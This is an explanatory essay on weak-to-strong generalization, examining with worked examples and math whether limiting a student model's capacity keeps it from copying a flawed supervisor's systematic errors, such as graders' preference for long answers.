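# When a supervisor's mistakes are simple to represent, limiting the student's capacity does not stop it copying them

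## Training on flawed labels with a restricted student

A machine-learning model learns a task from labelled examples, which are examples with the answers attached. Developers usually pretrain a language model first, teaching it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of labelled examples, where the labels might mark whether an answer is correct or which of two replies is better. The labels come from a *supervisor*, which may be a person, another model or a mechanical rule. The model that trains on them is the *student*. The *intended concept* is what the supervisor was trying to label, such as whether an answer is correct.

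Supervisors make mistakes, and those mistakes end up in the training data. This matters most when the student is more capable than the supervisor, because the student might have got some of those cases right by itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which people then have to judge as safe or dangerous to run. People will get some of these judgements wrong, so a student trained on them could learn to recognise either code that is dangerous or code that looks dangerous to people.

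### Supervisor, student and ceiling

We can't measure which of the two a student has learned without knowing the right answers, and in the code example nobody knows them. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, avoided this problem by using a small model in place of the people, on tasks with known answers. Their experiment uses three models. The supervisor is a small pretrained model, which they fine-tune on true labels and then use to label new examples, some of them incorrectly. The student is a larger pretrained model, which they fine-tune on the supervisor's labels. The third model, called the *ceiling*, is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on true labels. It indicates how well the larger model can do on the task when its labels are correct.

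If the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, that is *weak-to-strong generalization*. The usual measure of it is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student, which built on a newer vision model, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 0.42.

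A PGR of 1 means that the flawed labels did no harm. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, also scores 0. PGR falls below 0 if the student does worse than its supervisor. It is uninformative when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is tiny. EleutherAI left four of its 25 datasets out of its results because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them.

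Researchers still regularly use PGR, though a score is specific to the models and task that produced it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 on the same dataset, but Anthropic found no statistically significant gain when it tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model.

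PGR has another limitation that matters more here. It depends only on how many answers the student gets right, not on where its mistakes came from. A student that made none of its supervisor's mistakes but just as many new ones would have a PGR of 0, the same as a student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes. The part of the supervisor's error that survives in the student is the *transmitted error*. To measure it, we have to count how often the student gives the same wrong answer on inputs the supervisor got wrong.

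### Activations, probes and other limits

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, and passes the list to the next layer. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and they must contain any information the model has computed about the text so far.

A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights and the threshold and leaves the model unchanged. If the activations have 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable ones, while the model has billions. A probe can also predict a quantity, using the total as its prediction. A property is *linearly available* if such a probe can predict it from the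 activations. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's answer from its activations at the end of the question. On ordinary language tasks, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the typical length. Because a probe this simple can't do much computing of its own, they take its success as a sign that the activations already contained the information.

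Probes are useful for looking inside a model, but a probe can also *be* the student. The image student above was one: Burns and colleagues froze the vision model and trained only a linear probe on top. That makes it an example of a *capacity restriction*, meaning any limit on what the student can fit. The usual ones are these:

- A linear probe lets the student use only what is linearly available in the frozen activations.
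- A low-rank update, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each of the model's weight matrices and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices, so that the correction can act along only a few directions (eight, in EleutherAI's experiments).
- Weight decay puts a price on large weights, so that they persist only where they improve the fit by more than they cost.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at every training step, which stops the student from relying on any small group of them.
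- Early stopping ends the training before the student has fitted the labels as closely as it could.

Early stopping normally ends training when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves. In this setting, the supervisor labels the held-out examples too, so the accuracy used to decide when to stop reflects the same mistakes as the training data.

These limits are quite different from one another for large networks but have more in common for simpler students. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) treats linear probes, weight penalties and early stopping as members of one mathematical family, in which the student's predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels it receives. Full fine-tuning of a network falls outside that family.

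### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction rely on what the student has already learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to indicate which of the things the student already represents is the one wanted, and labels with mistakes may be good enough for that.

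The mistakes are supposed to be harder to learn. They come from the supervisor's own gaps and confusions, which the student has no particular reason to represent. To reproduce them, it would have to learn a patchwork of exceptions, which would take many weights or training steps. The concept also accounts for more of the labels. Suppose a yes-or-no task has equally many of each answer, and the supervisor is right 80% of the time. Learning the concept raises the student's agreement with the labels from 50% to 80%, and learning all of the mistakes as well would add only the last 20 points. So if capacity is scarce, the student should use it on the concept and run out before learning the mistakes.

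EleutherAI puts much the same idea in Bayesian terms. A restriction acts like a prior in favour of whatever is already prominent in the student. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, since those habits produced them, but a strong enough prior on the truth can outweigh that evidence. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a bottleneck that must be "tight enough to keep out the teacher's error" but loose enough to let the target through. In their models, the bottleneck is the number of labelled examples or the width of the student, and there is no explicit penalty.

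There is something to this. If a supervisor's label depends only on the input, then a student with unlimited data and no limit on what it can fit will reproduce the supervisor exactly, and its PGR will be 0. Any gain therefore depends on the student failing to fit *something*. The order in which students learn sometimes looks right as well. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training went on, and Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derive a similar pattern for a small neural network trained on plentiful data: the student corrects labels early on, and overtraining can then undo some of the benefit. Stopping in between is an obvious thing to try. (How restricted students have done in practice is a separate matter, and the record is mixed.)

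But the argument assumes that the concept is more accessible to the student than the mistakes are, meaning that this particular student needs less capacity, data or training to pick it up. The concept may be present in the student without being accessible, because a model can represent something in a form that takes several layers of further computation to extract, and a linear probe will then miss it. Being correct doesn't necessarily make the concept more accessible than the mistakes.

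### Long answers and unsure graders

Suppose people are grading answers as correct or incorrect. They grade well when they know the subject, but when they are unsure, they mark long answers correct and short ones incorrect, because a long answer looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. Their mistakes are a *systematic error*, meaning that they follow a pattern and can be predicted from the answer itself.

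Real people seem to favor longer answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers, mostly on subjects in which they had no expertise, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which they did barely better than chance either way. They were estimating probabilities, not producing training labels, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings of the same bias in several preference datasets, the kind of data developers train on, where annotators tended to pick the longer response.

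Length is also about as easy as any feature for a language model to represent. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, describes the length of the text so far as a low-level feature that the shallow layers already encode. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, which learn to score answers as human raters would, and reduced the length bias by removing a single linear direction from the activations. An older model in their set comes close to the student imagined here. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem, both of ordinary length, it chose no better than chance. When the researchers padded the correct solution to more than twice its length, the model chose it at a high rate. Several newer models penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had curated the training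 data to remove the preference for length. So a student learns to favour longer or shorter answers when the labels reward doing so, but it does not inevitably use length as a shortcut.

Suppose graders label 1,000 answers, half of them correct and half of them long, with no connection between the two. The graders know the subject for 600 answers and judge the other 400 by length. Length gives the right verdict on half of those 400, so the graders make 200 mistakes and are 80% accurate. The student is so restricted that it can follow only one feature. It reads length perfectly, and it reads correctness with an accuracy that depends on how linearly available correctness is. Training will favour whichever feature agrees better with the labels. For comparison, the table also includes graders who make 200 mistakes at random.

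| What the student follows | Agreement with graders who favour length | Agreement with graders who slip at random | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Correctness, read with 75% accuracy | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Correctness, read with 90% accuracy | 74% | 74% | 90% |
| Correctness, read perfectly | 80% | 80% | 100% |

If the student can read correctness with 90% accuracy, correctness fits the labels better than length does, so the restricted student follows correctness and ends up more accurate than the graders. At 75%, length fits the labels better, and a student that follows length repeats all 200 of the graders' mistakes and adds 300 of its own on answers that the graders judged correctly. With a ceiling of 100%, its PGR is −1.5. The two features fit the labels equally well when the student reads correctness with about 83% accuracy. Letting the probe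 weigh both features wouldn't help, because whenever two yes-or-no readings disagree, the probe's output matches the one with more weight. Loosening the limit would help somewhat, because a student with enough capacity to work out when the graders were unsure could match every label, which would return it to the graders' 80% accuracy and a PGR of 0.

Random mistakes don't cause this problem. Graders who make them are wrong just as often, but length now agrees with their labels only half the time, as it would by chance, and no other feature predicts the mistakes either. Correctness is the only pattern the student can learn from the labels. The student that judges correctness with 75% accuracy will still do worse than the graders, but it won't learn their mistakes. A student that judges correctness well will average the mistakes out.

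Restricting a student's capacity stops it from copying a supervisor's mistakes only when the intended concept is easier for it to learn than the mistakes. When the mistakes are easier to learn, a tighter limit can make the copying worse.

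## Measuring how simple a mistake is for a given student

How easy a mistake is to learn depends on the student. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained image networks of two designs on the same pictures to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. At a late layer of the plain convolutional networks, colour accounted for more of the variation in the activations than shape did. In ResNets, whose layers also pass their input straight on to later ones, shape accounted for more than colour. If a supervisor sorted objects by colour when it should have used shape, its mistakes would be more prominent in the activations of a plain convolutional student than in those of a ResNet.

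Different measures of accessibility can give conflicting results. For example, both designs learned colour faster than shape, even though shape was more prominent in one of them.

### Probe accuracy

The obvious measure is a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the feature. It takes little compute and shows what a linear student could read with plenty of labels, but it doesn't reflect how hard the probe was to train. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, demonstrated this by training small neural networks as probes on the activations of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. Some probes predicted each word's part of speech, and others predicted a meaningless tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probes got 93.7% of the parts of speech right and 96.3% of the meaningless tags, so judging by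 accuracy, the arbitrary tags, which the probe had to memorise, were more accessible than grammar.

A probe can also succeed by using directions along which the activations barely vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that a probe with no penalty on its weights amplifies such directions if they happen to correlate with the feature. The network itself may not use them.

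### Codelength

Voita and Titov's alternative is to treat learning as a way of compressing labels. Imagine a sender who has the inputs and their labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a small first block of labels in full. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at items $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total number of bits is

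$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ items. The total is the feature's *codelength*. It is short if the probe can pick up the feature from a few examples.

Suppose we have 1,000 answers, each labeled as long or short and as correct or incorrect, and we use a probe to measure the codelength of each set of labels. The probabilities below are invented and represent the probability the probe gives to the true label. A label's codelength is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.60 gives 0.737 bits.

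| Answers | Probability, length | Bits | Probability, correctness | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (no probe yet) | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.95 | 7.4 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.98 | 5.8 | 0.75 | 83.0 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 8.7 | 0.99 | 8.7 |
| Total | | 122 | | 265 |

The probes perform equally well, but correctness takes more than twice as many bits to encode. Codelength also ranks the ELMo tasks more sensibly, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the meaningless ones.

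Voita and Titov also tried a code whose length explicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two tasks ranked the same way. They conclude that learning from little data and learning with a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity. If that also holds for students, limiting labels and limiting capacity should favour much the same features.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that codelength doesn't cleanly distinguish eliciting what a model already knows from teaching it something new, since both can improve predictions as the data grow. This distinction matters here because the case for restricting the student's capacity relies on elicitation.

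### Variance along the feature's direction

A feature can be linearly available and still be hard to learn, because the activations may hardly change when the feature does. Suppose correctness shifts the activations by ±0.1 along one direction and length shifts them by ±1 along another, with no noise. A linear probe can read both perfectly, but to output ±1 it needs a weight of 10 for correctness and only 1 for length. A weight penalty therefore discourages using correctness more than using length. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent also takes about 100 times as long to learn correctness, because its speed along a direction is proportional to the variance there.

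Lampinen and colleagues measure this variance by predicting the activations from the feature's value and calculating the share of the total variance that the prediction explains. They trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. When they kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

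They then trained new classifiers on these activations, with labels that agreed equally often with the easy and the hard feature. When both features predicted the labels well, linear and nonlinear classifiers relied much more on the easy one. When both predicted the labels poorly, the classifiers used them about equally. A student is in a similar position when its activations contain both the concept and the cue and it has to learn from labels which one to use.

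However, variance does not measure importance. The network above depended on its hard feature as much as its easy one. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also cautions that variance-based measures underrate features that lie along sparse or low-variance directions, so they are better for showing that a feature is prominent than that it is absent.

### Predicting which feature a model adopts

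Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether codelength predicts what a model learns in fine-tuning. In each of their tasks, a target feature determines the label, and a spurious feature usually occurs alongside it. They varied the share of training examples in which the spurious feature occurs without the target, since these examples are evidence against using the spurious feature. They divided the spurious feature's codelength by the target's. A ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract than the target.

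They started with a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2, which had a codelength of about 0.4 kilobits. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1 (0.29 kilobits), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the codelength was 398 kilobits, more than it would take to send all 200,000 labels without a model, because probes trained on the early blocks overfitted and predicted the later ones badly. With this target, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

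Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 datasets with spurious features such as sentence length or the presence of particular words. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of contradicting examples the model needed to become nearly perfect. The easier the target was relative to the spurious feature, the smaller that share, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and about −0.5 for GPT-2. BERT and T5 could learn every target when it was the only feature to learn, so when they failed, it was because an easier feature kept them from learning the target.

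Reinforcement learning gives similar results. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for continuing film reviews positively if the prompt had the target feature and negatively if it did not. These are four of their sentiment tasks:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Codelength, spurious | Codelength, target | Ratio | Contradicting examples needed |
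|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. The order is as expected, but the 50% probably makes the model look better than it is, because Cruz and colleagues counted the examples needed for a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, and a model that always writes negative text does well on those. In the space-counting task, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when there were many contradicting examples, and they suspect the model had learned to always write negative text. They also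 left out training runs that failed to reach a good policy, and tested only one pair of features at a time.

Neither study establishes that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature, and a bias that resembles an extractable feature may have another cause. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez et al., 2024) studied models that turn documents into vectors for search. Gender was much easier to extract from the vectors than occupation, and the search results showed a gender bias. Removing gender from the vectors did not remove the bias, which suggests that it came from the queries or the documents.

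These experiments also differ from learning from a fallible supervisor because their labels and rewards always follow the target, so examples that contradict the spurious feature count against it. When a supervisor relies on length, length helps to predict the labels, and collecting more labels won't change that.

What more labels can do is change which feature is worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing whichever predictor $p$ gives the shortest total description:

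$$\text{total bits} = L(p) + N \times (\text{bits per label, given } p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of learning the predictor and $N$ is the number of labels. We can apply this to the graders who judge 40% of answers by length. In the codelength table, learning correctness costs 143 bits more than learning length. But correctness agrees with 80% of the graders' labels and length with only 70%, which works out at 0.72 and 0.88 bits per label. The saving of 0.16 bits per label pays back the 143 bits after about 900 labels. With fewer than that, length wins.

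With enough labels, the student stops favoring correctness, because a student that also learns when the graders are unsure can predict every label. If learning this takes another 1,000 bits, the better predictions make up for them at about 1,400 labels, and from then on the student copies the graders. If it takes less than about 650 bits, the student doesn't favor correctness at any number of labels.

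Marty and colleagues found both kinds of switch in networks that classified handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which the networks changed features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. The networks were small and had no pretraining. The theory also treats the features as strictly separate alternatives, whereas the networks moved gradually from one to the other.

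### Predictivity and availability

A student might adopt a cue because it predicts the labels well or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties *predictivity* and *availability* and vary them separately. Their artificial data contain a core feature and a shortcut. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature alone gives the right label. They make a feature more available by scaling up its signal and less available by passing it through extra nonlinear layers. They compare the network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier. Even an optimal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, so they count only the excess as bias.

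Networks can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, networks were biased towards the shortcut if its signal was 64 times as strong, and deeper networks were more biased. In photographs, a network that learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds also relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on waterbirds shown on land and landbirds shown on water.

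Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input). The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the strength of the feature's signal and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% ($\mu = 1.28$) and the shortcut has one of 85% ($\mu = 1.04$), then by this rule the shortcut's signal needs to be only about 1.24 times as strong as the core feature's for the network to become more sensitive to the shortcut.

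There is also a proof that linear networks have no such bias, and the linear networks tested showed little of it in practice. A linear probe may still be an unsafe student, though. If we multiply a feature by 64, an unrestricted linear model can compensate by making the weight 64 times smaller, but a student with a weight penalty or a short training run can't adjust as freely.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) finds that a linear network can favour a shortcut even after full training. The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel's *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that determines how fast the network learns it. After training for time $t$ at learning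 rate $\eta$, the error in that pattern is $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ times its initial value.

In their model, the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster $k$, and the size of the weight on that direction after training, are

$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

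where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Compare a cluster with 45% of the data and one with 5%, with $m_k = 1$ for both and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction almost four times as fast. The final weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the preference outlasts training. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the final weights are almost equal. Hermann and colleagues had assumed very small variances in their theory, and Lim and colleagues consider that risky for real data.

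They also checked a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and faces. They gave a set of labels a higher availability score the more closely it lined up with the top eigenfunctions, and the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they had identified the shortcut labels from the network's predictions on test images, so they had not predicted the shortcut in advance.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The theory covers only linear networks on an idealised mixture of clusters, and the result about eigenvalues assumes infinite width. Moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so the eigenvalues may be a poor guide to a fully trained network. The availability score can also miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

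### Flipped labels and substituted labels

We should apply these measures to the supervisor's *labelling rule*, because that is what a linear student learns. The rule may not be simple even if the student can easily recognise the *error region*, the set of inputs that the supervisor gets wrong.

Write the true answer as $y = +1$ for correct and $y = -1$ for incorrect, with equally many of each. Let $L$ be 1 for a long input and 0 for a short one, independently of $y$. Suppose the supervisor labels short inputs correctly and reverses its label on every long one:

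$$y' = y(1 - 2L)$$

The error region is very simple, since it is just the long inputs. A student that fits $y'$ with a weighted sum of $y$ and $L$ gives length no weight, because long inputs are labelled $+1$ as often as $-1$. The best weight on $y$ is the average of $y \cdot y'$, which is $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the share of long inputs. The fit is therefore $(1-2p)y$. As long as $p$ is below one half, this has the same sign as $y$, so the student gets every answer right despite the supervisor's mistakes.

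The student could copy the mistakes if its activations also contained the product $yL$ as a separate direction, because $y' = y - 2yL$. Networks sometimes represent such combinations. For example, *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network in which a linear readout can recover the exclusive-or of two features (whether exactly one is present). That readout needs much larger weights than one for a single feature, so a student with a weight penalty would still tend to prefer $y$.

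Now suppose the supervisor *substitutes* a cue $c$ for the truth on a random share $q$ of the inputs, where $c$ is $+1$ for a long answer and $-1$ for a short one. The average label for given values of $y$ and $c$ is

$$(1-q)y + qc$$

This is already a weighted sum, so a linear student can fit it exactly, including the cue term. With $q = 0.4$, as for the graders who judge by length when unsure, the fit is $0.6y + 0.4c$. A correct short answer scores 0.2 and an incorrect long one scores −0.2. The verdicts are all correct, but the scores also depend on the cue, which matters if developers use them to rank answers.

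The verdicts go wrong too if the student can't read $y$ well. If it has only a yes-or-no reading $r$ that matches $y$ with accuracy $a$, and the reading's errors are unrelated to length, the weight on $r$ is $(1-q)(2a-1)$ while the weight on $c$ remains $q$. The student follows the concept only if

$$(1-q)(2a-1) > q$$

For $q = 0.4$, that requires an accuracy above 83%, the same threshold as in the earlier example. The two kinds of supervisor compare as follows when each mislabels 20% of the answers:

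| | Flips the label on long answers | Substitutes length for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 20% of answers are long | 50% are long; $q = 0.4$ |
| Linear fit if the student reads $y$ perfectly | $0.6y$ | $0.6y + 0.4c$ |
| Linear fit if it reads $y$ with 75% accuracy | $0.3r$ | $0.3r + 0.4c$ |
| The student's accuracy in that case | 75% | 50% |

A student with a 75% reading does worse than either supervisor, but only the supervisor who substitutes length passes on its mistakes.

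A probe trained to predict *where the supervisor errs* would get this backwards. It would succeed completely on the flipped labels, where length alone identifies the errors, even though a linear student doesn't copy them. On the substituted labels, the errors fall among the answers the supervisor was unsure about, and are the long incorrect ones and the short correct ones. Neither length, correctness, nor a weighted sum of the two predicts these errors, so a linear probe with access to both would do no better than always guessing "no error". To predict whether a student will copy the errors, we would have to measure how accessible the cue is compared with the concept, and what fraction of the labels follow the cue.

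## How capacity limits filter the concept and the error

A supervisor's labels mix the concept with the error. Under a capacity limit, the student learns some patterns in these labels fully, others partly and the rest not at all. How much it learns of a pattern depends on how it represents that pattern, not on whether the pattern belongs to the concept or the error. For a linear student trained with squared error, we can calculate this amount exactly.

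### Patterns the student cannot represent

Let $f$ be the correct answer, a number that depends on the input, and let $g = f + e$ be the supervisor's label, so $e$ is the supervisor's error. For any function $h$ of the input, let $\|h\|^2$ be the average of its squared value over all inputs. The supervisor's mean squared error is then $\|e\|^2$.

Suppose the student can only output functions in some set $S$, such as all weighted sums of its activations. We can split any function $h$ into $Ph$, the closest function to it in $S$, and the remainder $Qh = h - Ph$. The remainder is uncorrelated with everything in $S$, so $\|h\|^2 = \|Ph\|^2 + \|Qh\|^2$.

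With plenty of data, a student trained on the supervisor's labels learns $Pg = Pf + Pe$. It differs from the truth by $Pe - Qf$, and since these two parts are uncorrelated, its mean squared error (its *risk*) is

$$\text{student risk} = A + \|Pe\|^2, \qquad A = \|Qf\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the part of the concept that the student can't represent, which is also the risk it would have if it trained on true labels. $\|Pe\|^2$ is the transmitted error. The supervisor's own risk is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$, so the student improves on it by

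$$\text{gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - A$$

The student drops whatever it can't represent of both the concept and the supervisor's errors. It fully copies every error that lies inside $S$, however small.

Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisor's risk is 5 and the student's own shortfall $A$ is 2. The error has two components, of sizes 4 and 1, and the student can represent only one of them. If it can represent the small one, its risk is 2 + 1 = 3, and it beats the supervisor. If it can represent the large one, its risk is 2 + 4 = 6, and it does worse. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. More generally, a supervisor with risk 5 could produce a student with a risk anywhere from 2 to 7. (They also prove that unlabelled data can't settle which case applies.)

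Shrinking $S$ never increases $\|Pe\|^2$, so a tighter limit never transmits more error in absolute terms. But it can increase $A$. If the limit removes a larger fraction of the concept than of the error, the student's output shrinks and error makes up a larger share of it, so the student's verdicts can depend more on the supervisor's mistakes.

### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the gain to a quantity that doesn't require true labels. The *misfit* is the mean squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the supervisor's labels. Their theorem is

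$$\text{student risk} \le \text{supervisor risk} - \text{misfit}$$

It assumes that the student can represent the concept exactly and that the set of functions the student chooses from is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set of linear probes on frozen activations is convex.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels. The truth is also in the set, and because the set is convex, so is every point on the line from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth were less than 90 degrees, moving a little along this line would bring the student closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already the closest point. So the angle is at least 90 degrees, and the squared distance from supervisor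 to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. For a linear probe the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit, $\|Qe\|^2$ in the notation above.

A student that fits its labels perfectly therefore gains nothing. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data.

A large misfit doesn't prove a gain, though, because it could mean that the student has failed to fit the concept rather than the error. If the labels are perfect but the student can't represent all of the concept, its misfit is $A$, and it does worse than the supervisor by exactly that amount. Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to students that can't quite represent the concept, but if the best available function has a risk of $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With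 $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that term is of order 0.1, which could far exceed a small misfit.

### Penalties and early stopping

Most limits weaken patterns without removing them entirely. Consider a single direction in the activations. Let $z$ be the activation along it, with mean zero and variance $\lambda$, and assume it is uncorrelated with the other directions. Without a limit, the best weight on $z$ is $w^* = \mathbb{E}[gz]/\lambda$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A *ridge penalty*, which is the usual form of weight decay for a linear student, adds $\tau w^2$ to the loss. Minimising $\mathbb{E}[(g - wz)^2] + \tau w^2$ gives

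$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[gz]}{\lambda + \tau} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \tau}\, w^*$$

So a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ of the pattern gets through, whether it belongs to the concept or to the error.

Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weight from $w$ to $w + \eta(\mathbb{E}[gz] - \lambda w)$, which multiplies the remaining distance to $w^*$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Starting from zero, the weight after $t$ steps is

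$$w_t = \left[1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\right] w^*$$

The appendix of *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) derives the same recursion for all directions at once. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (2020) pairs the two limits by setting $\tau = 1/(\eta t)$, so that more training corresponds to a smaller penalty. With $\tau = 1$, or equivalently 100 steps of size 0.01, they let through the following:

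| Variance along the direction | Ridge penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 9 | 90% | 99.99% |

The two filters match only approximately. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, point out that no choice of penalty makes them identical for every variance, although both shrink low-variance directions the most. Early stopping separates high-variance from low-variance directions more sharply. One explanation, from *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026), is that continuous early-stopped training is the limit of fitting many heavily penalised ridge models in turn, each to what the previous ones left over. After a few rounds, the high-variance directions are almost completely fitted, while the low-variance ones have hardly been fitted at all.

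If we penalise the size of the student's *predictions* instead of its weights, every direction shrinks by the same factor, as Li and Cai note, so yes-or-no verdicts don't change.

Dropout favours features that many units carry redundantly. Suppose we switch off each activation with probability $p$ during training and scale up the rest to compensate. If $k$ units carry identical copies of a feature, a linear student with squared loss learns a fraction $1/(1 + p/((1-p)k))$ of the feature's full weight. At $p = 0.5$ that is 50% for a feature in one unit and 91% for a feature in ten, whatever the feature's variance. Dropout will therefore favour a supervisor's cue over the concept if the cue is spread over more units.

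### The price of a quiet direction

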